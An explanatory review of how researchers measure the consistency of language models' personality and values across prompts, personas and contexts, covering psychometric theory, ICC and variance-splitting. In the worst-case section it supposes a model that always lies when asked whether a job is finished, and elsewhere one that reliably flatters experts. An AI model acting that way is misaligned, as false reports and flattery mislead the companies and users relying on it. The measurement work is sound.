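# Measuring how consistent language models' values and personality are across contexts

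## What it would mean for a language model to be consistent

A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Psychologists have long used questionnaires to describe people's personalities and values, and researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models. Some want to compare models, while others use models to stand in for human survey respondents or hope to learn how a model will behave once a company deploys it. The answers are of little use for these purposes if they depend on incidental details of how the questions are asked, and they often change when someone rewords a question, tells the model to play a character or switches to another language. Research on consistency measures how much the answers change and whether a questionnaire score predicts what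 a model does.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model's answer depends only on what training has fixed in the model and on its *context*, the information it is given when it answers. The context includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents and the results of any tools the model has used. A person's survey answers can also be affected by things the experimenter doesn't control, such as a bad night's sleep or a recent quarrel. With a model, the experimenter can clear the conversation, change one word and ask again.

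A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, the software draws one according to those probabilities, and the chosen token joins the context for the next step. This draw is called *sampling*, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model has to rate a statement from 1 to 5 and gives a probability of 55 percent to "4", 35 percent to "3" and 10 percent to "5". In a hundred identical runs, about 45 will produce something other than 4. Experimenters can turn the randomness down until the software always takes the most likely token, and the model will then answer 4 almost every time. But "3" still has a probability of 35 percent, and a slightly different wording may be enough to make it the most likely answer. A single run with the randomness off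 can therefore make a model look more consistent than it is.

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict a vast amount of text by people with many different opinions and temperaments, and the resulting *base model* can continue a sermon or a tirade equally well. In *post-training*, developers narrow that range by training the model further on example conversations and on judgements about which answers are better, until it replies as an assistant with a particular manner and values. Its *default assistant character* is how it behaves when nobody has assigned it another character. A *persona* is a character assigned in a prompt, such as the wizard Gandalf.

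Post-training appears to make a model's answers more consistent as well as change their content. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave models a values questionnaire after short simulated chats on unrelated topics, then correlated each model's ranking of the values after one chat with its ranking after another. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Every model with instruction or chat training scored higher than its base version. Meta's largest Llama 2 model averaged 0.47 with chat training and 0.17 without. These models are now several generations old, and even 0.47 means the ranking changed a lot from one chat to another.

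### What the questionnaires ask

Most personality questionnaires are *self-reports*, in which respondents rate statements about their own traits, values or likely conduct. The standard scheme for traits is the Big Five. Languages contain thousands of words for personality, but ratings on them are correlated. For example, anxious people also tend to be fearful, and organized people tend to be hardworking. *Personality Genomics* recounts how psychologists in the mid-twentieth century used these correlations to condense the words into a short list. *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts*, a study that used a 60-item form, describes the five traits as openness (imagination, curiosity and a liking for variety), conscientiousness (order, self-discipline and a sense of duty), extraversion (being talkative, assertive and energetic), agreeableness (being trusting, modest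 and warm) and neuroticism (a tendency to be anxious, angry or depressed). The short form in *Personality Traits and Further Training* includes the item "is outgoing, sociable", which respondents rate on a five-point scale from "fully disagree" to "fully agree".

A value is something a person considers important, while a trait is a tendency to behave in some way. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values: universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Researchers usually measure them with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), in which respondents read short descriptions of people and say how much each person is like them. One description for benevolence is of someone who finds it very important to help the people nearby and wants to care for their well-being. The order of the ten scores matters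 most, because nearly everyone approves of nearly all the values to some degree, but people differ in which they put first.

Psychologists have some reason to trust people's self-reports of personality. According to *Personality Genomics*, ratings by friends and family and observations of how people use language tend to give similar results. We can't assume that a language model's self-reports match its behavior in the same way. Its training text includes a lot of writing about personality tests, and post-training rewards pleasant answers, so the model could produce an attractive profile regardless of how it behaves.

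### Changes that should and should not matter

Kovač and colleagues separate wanted from unwanted effects of context. A model told to play Gandalf ought to express different values from the same model told to play a villain. But a request for a joke a few messages earlier should not change how highly the model ranks tradition. Paraphrasing the question or reordering the answer options should not change its values either. A model may rightly behave differently in a different job or with a different user.

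A language model can be consistent in its priorities while its behaviour varies with the circumstances. Suppose one company deploys a model in a tutoring service for children, and another deploys the same model in a tool for engineers. When a child and an engineer each paste in an equation and ask for the solution, the model gives the child a hint and a question about the next step, and gives the engineer the solution. It did what served the person asking in both cases, though a measure that counts direct answers would rate it as inconsistent. But if the child rewords the request slightly and receives the full solution, the model is inconsistent, because the child's needs have not changed.

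A model can give identical answers in every context without having a consistent trait or value. The short Big Five form that contains "is outgoing, sociable" also contains "is reserved", which counts towards the opposite end of the same trait. A model that picks "fully agree" for every item will agree with both, in every run and under every paraphrase. Its answers are perfectly repeatable, but they express a *response bias*, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the question, rather than a trait. Post-training can produce a less obvious version of this problem, in which a model learns one stock reply about the importance of honesty and gives it in every context, but is honest in some actual tasks and not in others.

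Consistency is hardest to define for personas because, as Kovač and colleagues point out, the desirable behaviour depends on the use. For an assistant that must resist misuse, it may be best if no role-play instruction can change the values it expresses, but a social scientist who wants to simulate a varied population needs those values to change with every persona. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which changes should matter.

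### The person-situation debate

Psychologists argued for decades over a similar problem in people. In 1929, Theodore Newcomb studied how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. If extraversion is a broad trait, the boys who talk most at meals should also be the ones who seek company at play, but the average correlation between situations was about 0.14. Walter Mischel's book *Personality and Assessment* (1968) gathered many similar results. Correlations between a personality score and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and another, rarely exceeded 0.30, or 0.40 at most. Many readers concluded that personality traits barely exist. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) later argued that researchers had looked for consistency in the wrong places.

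Defenders of traits disputed that these correlations are small. In W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, the psychologist David Funder notes that, by one common conversion, a correlation of 0.40 means predicting correctly 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. He and Daniel Ozer also recalculated the effects of situations in famous experiments on helping, obedience and attitude change, and found that these were about 0.40 or less too. A later review put the typical effect of a situation in social psychology at 0.21. Weak prediction from traits therefore does not show that behavior depends mainly on situations.

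Psychologists still interpret the same correlations differently. According to the W. W. Norton chapter, the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative in a queue at a government office. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, concludes nearly the opposite, that the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. Fleeson's claim is safer with correlations of 0.3 to 0.4, because the most talkative guest will probably talk more than average in the seminar but will seldom talk the most.

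**Averaging over many acts.** From 1979 onwards, Seymour Epstein answered Mischel by arguing that a single act is a poor measurement because chance and circumstance affect it. Averaging over many acts largely cancels these effects. If single situations correlate at only 0.14, as Newcomb's did, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that averages over 21 situations should correlate at about 0.77 with averages over another 21 of the same sort. *How Similar Are Students’ Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* notes that Epstein saw no conflict between broad traits and strong effects of situations.

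By this standard, a language model is consistent if its average over one large set of contexts matches its average over another and differs from the averages of other models, even if its answers vary a good deal from one to the next. The drawback is that averages are not enough to predict what a model will do in a particular context. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) illustrates this with the weather. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages could not forecast tomorrow's weather. A company that deploys a model has the same problem, because a model that is honest on average may still deceive users in one rare kind of task while barely changing its average.

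**If-then patterns.** Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that the variation itself is informative. Their main evidence came from another summer camp, for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how the child behaved in five situations: when a peer teased them, when a peer approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult warned, punished or praised them. The researchers then scored each child against the norm for each situation, which removed differences shared by most children, such as being angrier when teased than when praised. If only noise remained, a child's profile of scores across the five situations in one set of episodes would be unrelated to their profile in another set.

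The profiles did recur, with Mischel and Shoda reporting average correlations of 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. The pattern is therefore much clearer for some behaviours than for others, and it is weak for prosocial talk. One boy was far more aggressive than his peers when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than they were when another child approached him kindly. Another child was at his most aggressive when other children approached him kindly. Questionnaire studies suggest that these if-then patterns are sizeable overall. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* reviews a study of Dutch and Italian students in which general differences between people, general differences between situations and individual if-then patterns each accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in Big Five ratings.

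Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of 63 college students and found that those who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent from one situation to another than the rest. But the if-then profiles of these self-described consistent students recurred with a correlation near 0.5, compared with almost zero for students who considered themselves variable. People may see themselves as consistent because their behaviour varies across situations in a stable pattern.

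On the if-then view, a language model is consistent if it departs from the norm in the same way whenever the same kind of situation recurs. For example, a model might give way more readily than other models when a user claims to be a doctor, and less readily when the user is a student. If it does so again in fresh conversations of both kinds, it is consistent, even if its overall rate of giving way is ordinary. A model can be consistent in this sense and still have a fault, such as reliably flattering experts.

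**Traits as distributions.** Fleeson had people rate their current behaviour on a seven-point scale several times a day for a few weeks. A typical person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than people's averages differed from each other, and about as much as the person's emotions did. Yet people's averages for one week correlated at around 0.9 with their averages for another. He concluded that a trait is best understood as a distribution of momentary states. Everyone acts quiet at times and outgoing at others, and people differ in where their distribution is centred.

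This view suits language models well because a model's answers to any prompt are sampled from a distribution. On Fleeson's account, a model is consistent if the centre and spread of its behaviour stay the same from one large batch of conversations to the next. Experimenters can also separate two sources of spread that can't be separated in people. They can run a model a thousand times in an identical context to measure the variation from sampling, then change the context to measure how much variation that adds. Choosing the contexts is difficult. One week of a person's life resembles the next, which helps explain the high correlations, but a model's centre depends on the mix of tasks the experimenter selects. Including more counselling and less programming could move the centre even if the model hasn't changed.

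Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, applied Whole Trait Theory, the later form of Fleeson's approach, to agents prompted to be high or low in one Big Five trait. Each agent talked with a neutral partner in four tasks, including a dispute over a refund and a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire. Agents with a highly agreeable persona reached agreement in 20 percent of the disputes and 90 percent of the rescue decisions, compared with 0 and 70 percent for disagreeable personas. Agreement rates differed widely between the two tasks, but agreeable personas had the higher rate in both. Extraverts, however, reached agreement less often than introverts in the dispute (10 versus 20 percent) and twice as often in the rescue decision (80 versus 40 percent).

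Han and colleagues interpret such shifts as human-like adaptation rather than inconsistency, but their data don't settle the question. All the agreement rates are multiples of ten, which suggests around ten conversations per condition, so a single conversation could account for the flip in the dispute. The dispute was also harder than the rescue for every persona, which reflects the nature of refund disputes more than any agent's character. The camp study dealt with both problems by scoring each child against the norm for the situation and checking the profile in a second set of episodes. A model's if-then pattern would need the same two steps before anyone could tell it apart from noise.

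## How stability is put into numbers

The same answers can look stable on one measure and unstable on another. Some measures show how much a score changes, some show whether models keep the same rank order, and others show how much of the variation comes from lasting differences between models. Distinguishing a trait from a response bias requires a different kind of analysis.

In an invented example, three models fill in an agreeableness questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, after a short chat about chess, cooking or tax.

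| Model | Chess | Cooking | Tax | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

### How far a score moves

The simplest measure is the change in the average score from one context to another, divided by the standard deviation (SD), which is the typical distance of scores from their average:

shift = (average in the new context − average in the old context) / SD

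*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for personality scores before and after a described life event. Dividing by the SD makes questionnaires with different scales comparable, but the average can hide changes in opposite directions. Between the chess chat and the cooking chat, the scores of models A and B fall by 0.4 points and C's rises by 0.4, so the average falls by only 0.13. The SD across models, pooled over the two contexts, is 0.48. The shift is therefore −0.28, which most psychologists would call small, even though every model's score changed by more than 0.8 of an SD.

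The choice of SD matters just as much. In studies of people, the SD usually reflects how much people differ from each other. If an experimenter instead asks one model the same questions many times with the randomness turned down, the SD might be only 0.05, which makes a move of 0.4 points a shift of eight SDs. A claim that a model's personality shifts far more than a person's therefore means little unless both shifts are measured with the same kind of SD.

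The *coefficient of variation* is the SD divided by the average, usually written as a percentage. It is meant to show how large the variation is relative to the score. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to each Big Five trait over 100 runs. But a personality scale has no natural zero, so the coefficient depends on the direction in which the scale is scored. Suppose a model averages 1.5 on a 1-to-5 neuroticism scale with an SD of 0.3, which gives a coefficient of 20 percent. If the experimenter scores the same answers in the other direction, as emotional stability, the average becomes 4.5, the SD stays at 0.3 and the coefficient drops to 7 percent.

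When the average is near zero, the coefficient of variation can be very large even if the answers vary little. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave clinical questionnaires to language models, and some of its most extreme coefficients came from scales on which the models scored close to zero, including one for bodily complaints. Others, above 200 percent, came from scales with higher averages, where the answers did vary a lot. Readers need the averages and SDs alongside the coefficients to tell these cases apart.

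Low coefficients can also inspire too much confidence. Some researchers treat anything below 10 percent as precise, but *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that this threshold guarantees only that at least 75 percent of results lie within 20 percent of the average. If a model averages 4 on a five-point scale, up to a quarter of its scores could fall outside the range from 3.2 to 4.8.

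### Whether models and values keep their order

*Rank-order stability* is the correlation between the models' ranking on a trait in one context and their ranking on the same trait in another. It is useful for checking whether the most agreeable model in one test will be the most agreeable in the next. In the example, the models rank A, B, C after the chess and tax chats but A, C, B after the cooking chat. The rank correlation is 1 between chess and tax and 0.5 for each of the other two pairs, so the average is 0.67.

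This measure does not detect changes that all the models share. If a hostile user made every model two points less agreeable, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. It can also exaggerate small changes, because two models that differ by 0.01 may swap places by chance. With only three models and no ties, the rank correlation between two contexts can take just four values (−1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1), so a single swap changes the result a lot.

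*Profile stability* is the same calculation within one model, applied to its ranking of the ten Schwartz values. It shows, for example, whether the model always puts benevolence above tradition. Here too, lowering all ten values by one point doesn't change the result. A high figure also doesn't show that the profile is distinctive, since every model could have the same one. When Kovač and colleagues had a model play fictional characters, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.15 as the preceding chats grew longer, but profile stability held up. This happened because the characters' values were converging on a common profile, which profile stability alone would not have revealed.

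### Comparing whole sets of answers

Averages and rankings discard most of the information in repeated runs. Suppose a model answers "3" every time in one context, but in another it answers "1" half the time and "5" the other half. Its average is 3 in both contexts, even though it never gives the same answer in both.

The *Jensen-Shannon distance* catches such changes by comparing the full distributions of answers. The experimenter records how often the model picks each option in context P and in context Q, then averages the two distributions to get a mixture M. The distance is

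√( ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M) )

where KL(P, M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over all options of P's probability times the logarithm of P's probability divided by M's. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no answers. The model in the last paragraph would get a 1. The method needs no numerical scale, so it also works for multiple-choice questions whose options have no order. That makes it a candidate wherever researchers define consistency as similar answers, as Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, do for paraphrases, related questions, answer formats and translations.

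When the options have an order, the distance does not reflect it. A change from always answering "4" to always answering "5" gives a distance of 1, the same as a change from "1" to "5". Chance also pushes the distance above zero. The model in the earlier sampling example answers "4", "3" and "5" with probabilities of 55, 35 and 10 percent. One batch of ten runs might contain six 4s, three 3s and one 5, and the next might contain five 4s, four 3s and one 5. The distance between them is 0.09, although nothing about the model or the context has changed. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the distance between two batches from the same context as a baseline before treating a distance between contexts as a real difference.

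### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses stability as a share of variance, the square of the SD. In the general form that Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give for it,

ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between models, rather than from changes in each model's scores across contexts. When the ICC is near 1, a single score is a good guide to how a model compares with the others.

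To compute it for the table, take each model's distance from the overall average of 3.87, square the distances and add them up. Multiplying by the number of contexts, 3, and dividing by the number of models minus one gives the *mean square between models*, 0.76. Next, subtract from each score the model's own average and the amount by which that context raises or lowers all the models together. The remainders, squared, added and divided by 4 (models minus one times contexts minus one), give the *residual mean square*, 0.093. With k contexts, the formulas are

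ICC(3,1) = (between − residual) / (between + (k − 1) × residual)

ICC(3,k) = (between − residual) / between

The first 3 in ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,3) refers to a design that treats the contexts as a fixed set. ICC(3,1) is the reliability of a single score, which here is 0.667 / 0.947 = 0.70. ICC(3,3) is the reliability of the average of three scores, which is 0.667 / 0.76 = 0.88. Yu and colleagues follow a common convention in which values from 0.50 to 0.75 are moderate and values from 0.75 to 0.90 are good. A researcher could therefore report either moderate or good reliability for the same nine scores, depending on which ICC they use.

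Both formulas measure *consistency*, which means they ignore any effect that a context has on all the models alike. Liljequist and colleagues also describe a version for *absolute agreement*, which counts that effect as unwanted variance. For n models it adds a term to the bottom of the fraction:

ICC(A,1) = (between − residual) / (between + (k − 1) × residual + (k / n) × (context − residual))

Here "context" is the mean square between contexts. If the cooking chat had raised every model's score by one more point, the consistency ICC would still be 0.70, but the absolute-agreement ICC would be only 0.35. Someone choosing the most agreeable model needs the consistency ICC, while someone who wants a model to behave the same everywhere needs the absolute-agreement ICC. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when scores shift together like this.

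ICC(3,1) is a consistency measure in the standard naming scheme, which *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* sets out in a table. *PTCBENCH*, however, calls its ICC(3,1) a measure of absolute agreement, so readers can't tell whether a context that moved every score equally would have lowered the figure.

### Why the ICC depends on the other models

Now suppose the three models had the same average. Subtract 0.6 from each of A's scores and add 0.4 to each of C's.

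| Model | Chess | Cooking | Tax | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| C | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Each model's scores change across contexts exactly as before, so the residual mean square is still 0.093. But the mean square between models is now zero, so ICC(3,1) is −0.093 / 0.187 = −0.5. A share of variance can't be negative. Liljequist and colleagues explain that a negative ICC is a bad estimate, which can occur by chance when there are few subjects, and researchers read it as zero. An ICC of zero here means that scores can't distinguish the models because they no longer differ in any lasting way, not that the models have become erratic.

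Removing model C from the original table instead raises the ICC to 1, because A and B differ by exactly 0.6 in every context, which makes the residual zero. Yet both models still move by 0.4 points between chess and cooking. The ICC therefore depends on which models the researcher chose to compare. Five polished assistants with similar manners will tend to get a low ICC, and adding one blunt model can raise it without changing any of the original five.

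*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same effect with a related coefficient. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against checklists and got 4.72 percent of its verdicts wrong. Zhu then simulated a grader with that error rate and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and reliability rose from 0.01 to 0.68. On the real answers, reliability was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, so it was almost useless for measuring how well the model graded.

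Psychologists have had this problem when studying people. Some laboratory tasks produce an effect in nearly everyone, and *The reliability paradox* explains that these tasks often rank individuals poorly because people differ little in the size of the effect. *Are we capturing individual differences?* concludes that reliability is a property of the sample rather than the test, so each study should measure it again. A questionnaire's published ICC, whether from people or from earlier models, doesn't apply to a new set of models.

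A single ICC can also hide large differences in how stable the models are. In the original table, model C alone accounts for two thirds of the residual. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) used a similar ratio in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They asked twelve models ten questions from an international values survey, each in 30 wordings. For each model and question, they divided the noise (the SD across repeated runs plus the SD across wordings) by the SD between models. The noise was larger than the SD between models in 49 of 117 cases.

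On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the median ratio was a fairly good 0.57, in part because four of the models answered 10 out of 10 every time. The median doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer differed from its reference answer in 25 of the 29 other wordings. Many of these changes must have been small, since the count includes one-point changes and the SD across wordings was 1.23 points on a ten-point scale. Nguyen and Ahmad also had to decide how to treat refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the same question in all 30 wordings, so there was no variation to measure, and a carelessly written script would have recorded the model as perfectly stable.

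### Splitting the variance

*Generalisability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, goes further than the ICC by estimating each source of variation separately. For a language model, a score is the sum of five parts:

score = overall average + model + context + model-by-context + sampling noise

The model part is how much a model's average differs from the other models' averages. The context part is a shift that all the models share, as when every model answers more warmly after a friendly chat. The model-by-context part is how much a model departs from that shared shift. A recurring if-then pattern, like those Mischel and Shoda looked for in children, would show up here. Sampling noise is the variation between runs in the same context.

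The nine scores in the original table aren't enough to estimate all of these, because each model answered only once in each context. The variance between models is (0.76 − 0.093) / 3 = 0.222. The estimate for the shared context part is slightly negative, so it is set to zero. The remaining 0.093 combines model-by-context variation with sampling noise, and only repeated runs in the same context can separate the two. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how prompt changes affect test performance, treats its estimate for prompt changes as an upper limit because some of that variation could be noise.

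Suppose repeated runs showed that 0.063 of the residual was model-by-context variation and 0.030 was noise. An experimenter could then predict how reliable a larger study would be. For each model's average over c contexts with r runs in each,

reliability = V(model) / ( V(model) + V(model-by-context) / c + V(noise) / (c × r) )

where V stands for variance. Twelve scores per model, spread as four runs in each of three contexts, would give a reliability of 0.90. One run in each of twelve contexts would give 0.97 at the same cost. Extra runs reduce only the noise, while extra contexts reduce both terms. To find out how closely the averages match the models' true levels, rather than only how well they separate the models, the experimenter would add V(context) / c to the bottom of the fraction.

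A longer questionnaire doesn't make up for testing a model in only one context. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a similar limit in benchmarks where one language model, the judge, grades the answers of others. If a judge favours a particular system, adding more test questions never averages out that bias, and only adding more judges does. Likewise, giving a model a thousand personality items after the same chess chat measures precisely how it answers after that chat, but not how it answers in other contexts.

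In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between three judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the uncertainty in the average score on a safety benchmark, and their disagreements over particular items accounted for another 16.7 percent. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error (the typical error of the average) by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions cut it by only about 5 percent more, at 120 times the cost. Messing also found that error bars omitting variation from prompts and judges become more misleading as the number of test items grows, because they keep shrinking while the omitted error doesn't. Personality questionnaires have no judge, so the share due to each source will differ, and a small pilot study is the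 safest way to measure it.

Even when variance is fully split into its sources, the share each source explains depends on which total it is divided by. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave models 14,000 personas built from real survey respondents. The personas explained 0.70 of the variance in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 0.73 of the variance in GPT-5-mini's. When the explained variance was divided by the variance in the real people's answers instead, the figures were 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini, which reversed the order of the two models. The same background facts explained only 0.19 of the variance in the real people's answers. A researcher who wants to simulate a population should therefore not aim for the highest share, because real people with the same profile disagree with each other.

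### What averaging does and does not fix

The gap between ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) follows from the Spearman-Brown formula. If a single measurement has reliability R, the average of k measurements has reliability

k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

Averaging several scores gives a more reliable measure because chance errors partly cancel, as Epstein argued about people. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an ICC of 0.70 for a single score rises to 0.88 for the average of three. Yu and colleagues report an ICC of 0.67 for a single test of GPT-4o-mini and 0.91 for the average, which is about what the formula predicts for five runs.

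Averaging does not make a model's answers more consistent. The earlier model that answers "4" in 55 percent of runs has an average answer of 3.75. A hundred runs are enough to estimate that average to within about 0.06, but a single answer still typically differs from it by about 0.6. Someone comparing two models can use the averaged figure, but the single-measurement figure is the relevant one for a user who asks only once.

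*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or more. It interprets this as steady generation by those 25 models, not as evidence that the scales would work for others. Repeated runs of one questionnaire also do not show how the models would score after a different conversation.

### Averages and worst cases

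An average score can hide where a model fails. Two models might each answer honestly 99 percent of the time across a hundred kinds of task. One gives false answers 1 percent of the time in every kind of task. The other is honest in ninety-nine kinds and always lies in the remaining one, such as when a user asks whether it has finished a job. A company that used the second model to report on finished jobs would be deceived every time. An average over a long session can similarly hide a drift gap, the difference between a model's scores early and late in the session.

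A report therefore also needs figures for the bad end of the distribution, such as the worst context's score or the share of contexts in which the model falls below an acceptable level. These figures are harder to estimate than averages. Suppose a model behaves well 90 percent of the time in each of a hundred contexts, and the experimenter tries each context ten times. There is a 72 percent chance that at least one context will show six or fewer good results by luck. The worst result also tends to look worse as the experimenter tests more contexts. The experimenter can correct for this by rerunning the contexts that looked bad and judging them only on the new runs.

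Finding no failures is weak evidence that a model is stable. If a model shows no failures in 300 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With a million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 failures. The calculation also covers only contexts like those tested, so no number of clean runs on ordinary requests can rule out a failure that occurs only in other kinds of situations.

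### What a report of stability should state

A stability figure applies only to the contexts in which it was measured, so a report should list them and explain how the researchers chose them. Five topics of small talk are a much milder test than five hostile users. *PTCBENCH* accepted a score only if the averaged ICC across runs exceeded 0.8, and it reran the less consistent trials. This makes the models look steadier than they would to a user. Researchers should also report any such filter, along with refusals and answers that the software could not read.

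**Runs.** A study should report the number of runs in each context and whether its figure comes from one run or an average. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes repeating the same prompt from rewording it, and a study needs both. Repetition is still necessary when randomness is set to zero, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change an answer, and a company may update a model without notice. Messing cites work in which accuracy varied between supposedly deterministic runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

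**Unit of comparison.** An ICC can compare models, personas, traits or tasks, and its meaning depends on which. Yu and colleagues give a separate ICC for each model, so they must be comparing traits or questionnaire items within that model, and a model with a very uneven profile can more easily get a high ICC. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares tasks. Its ICC is high when an agent reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others. An agent that solved every task 99 percent of the time would score near zero because the tasks would hardly differ, although few people would call it inconsistent. Reporting the SD between units alongside the ICC lets readers spot such cases.

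Mustahsan and colleagues found that their ICC estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks but needed at least 32 on complex reasoning. But more runs can't make up for having few models. For the three models in the original table, the ICC of 0.70 has a 95 percent confidence interval of zero to 0.99.

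## Experiments that reword the questions

An experimenter can test consistency by changing a question's form while keeping its meaning fixed. They might paraphrase it, reverse the answer options, shuffle the questions, ask for a list of arguments instead of a number, or let the model see its earlier answers. Such changes often alter the answers, though studies disagree about how much.

### Early tests with equivalent prompts

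By 2023, three research groups had given personality questionnaires to language models, each with its own template. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, tried all three templates on the same models. One template lists lettered options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", another lists numbered options from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and the third just asks for a number from 1 to 5. With the randomness almost off, ChatGPT got these average scores on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire:

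| Template | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.48 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 3.72 | 4.27 |
| Numbered options | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
| Number from 1 to 5 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 |

The scores differ much more between templates than between traits, so the template seems to have raised or lowered the scores for all five traits together. A response bias could produce this pattern. Gupta and colleagues also reversed the order of the options. Across both experiments, ChatGPT's scores differed significantly in 29 of 30 comparisons, and three Llama 2 models' scores did in 19 to 26 of 30. In studies of people, reversing the options made no real difference to their scores.

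In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested even smaller changes. They turned 39 questionnaires into 693 yes-or-no questions and gave them to 17 models, most with 13 billion parameters or fewer. (A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) Adding one space after a colon could stop Falcon-7B from giving any valid answers. GPT-4 nearly always gave a valid answer, but it changed 6 or 7 percent of its answers when the spacing changed, and 12 percent when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon.

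Shu and colleagues also reversed the meaning of each statement, which should reverse the answer. Ten of the 15 models scored near or below chance on this test. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 60 percent on all four of the study's consistency checks, which covered two kinds of negation, reversed options, and "true or false" in place of "yes or no". The negated questions are needed because a model that always answers yes will pass the other two checks. BLOOMZ-1B1 kept at least 95 percent of its answers when the spacing and punctuation changed, but did badly on negation.

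Getting a valid answer is now a much smaller problem. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) rejected only about 2 percent of answers to a plainly worded prompt, and about 1.2 percent when they asked for JSON, a structured data format. But format has continued to affect which answer the model gives.

### Four kinds of consistency

In 2024, Moore and colleagues tested mostly larger models and reached a more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to write roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and measured four kinds of consistency. *Paraphrase consistency* means giving the same answer to different wordings of a question. *Topic consistency* means taking the same side on related questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. *Use-case consistency* means taking the same side in a multiple-choice answer and in free text, and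 *multilingual consistency* means giving the same answer to a question in different languages. Topic consistency is the least strict of the four, since a person can oppose euthanasia on moral grounds and still want it to be legal.

The measure of inconsistency is 0 when a model's answers are identical and about 0.46 when it switches completely between two options. On controversial US topics, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 across related questions, while 84 human participants averaged 0.29. The model's score was 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia. Llama 3 70B was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17 percent more consistent.

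The comparison with people probably overstates how consistent the models are relative to people. Moore and colleagues used the probability that a model gave to each option, but they could only record which option a person chose, so a person who changes their answer counts as having switched completely. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 55 percent under one wording and 45 percent under another scores close to zero for inconsistency, even though its most likely answer has changed.

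This may also help explain why base models were mostly more consistent than their post-trained versions, the opposite of what Kovač and colleagues found for rankings of values. A base model that splits its probability evenly between "yes" and "no" on every question will score as very consistent on this measure.

### Answer scales and forced choices

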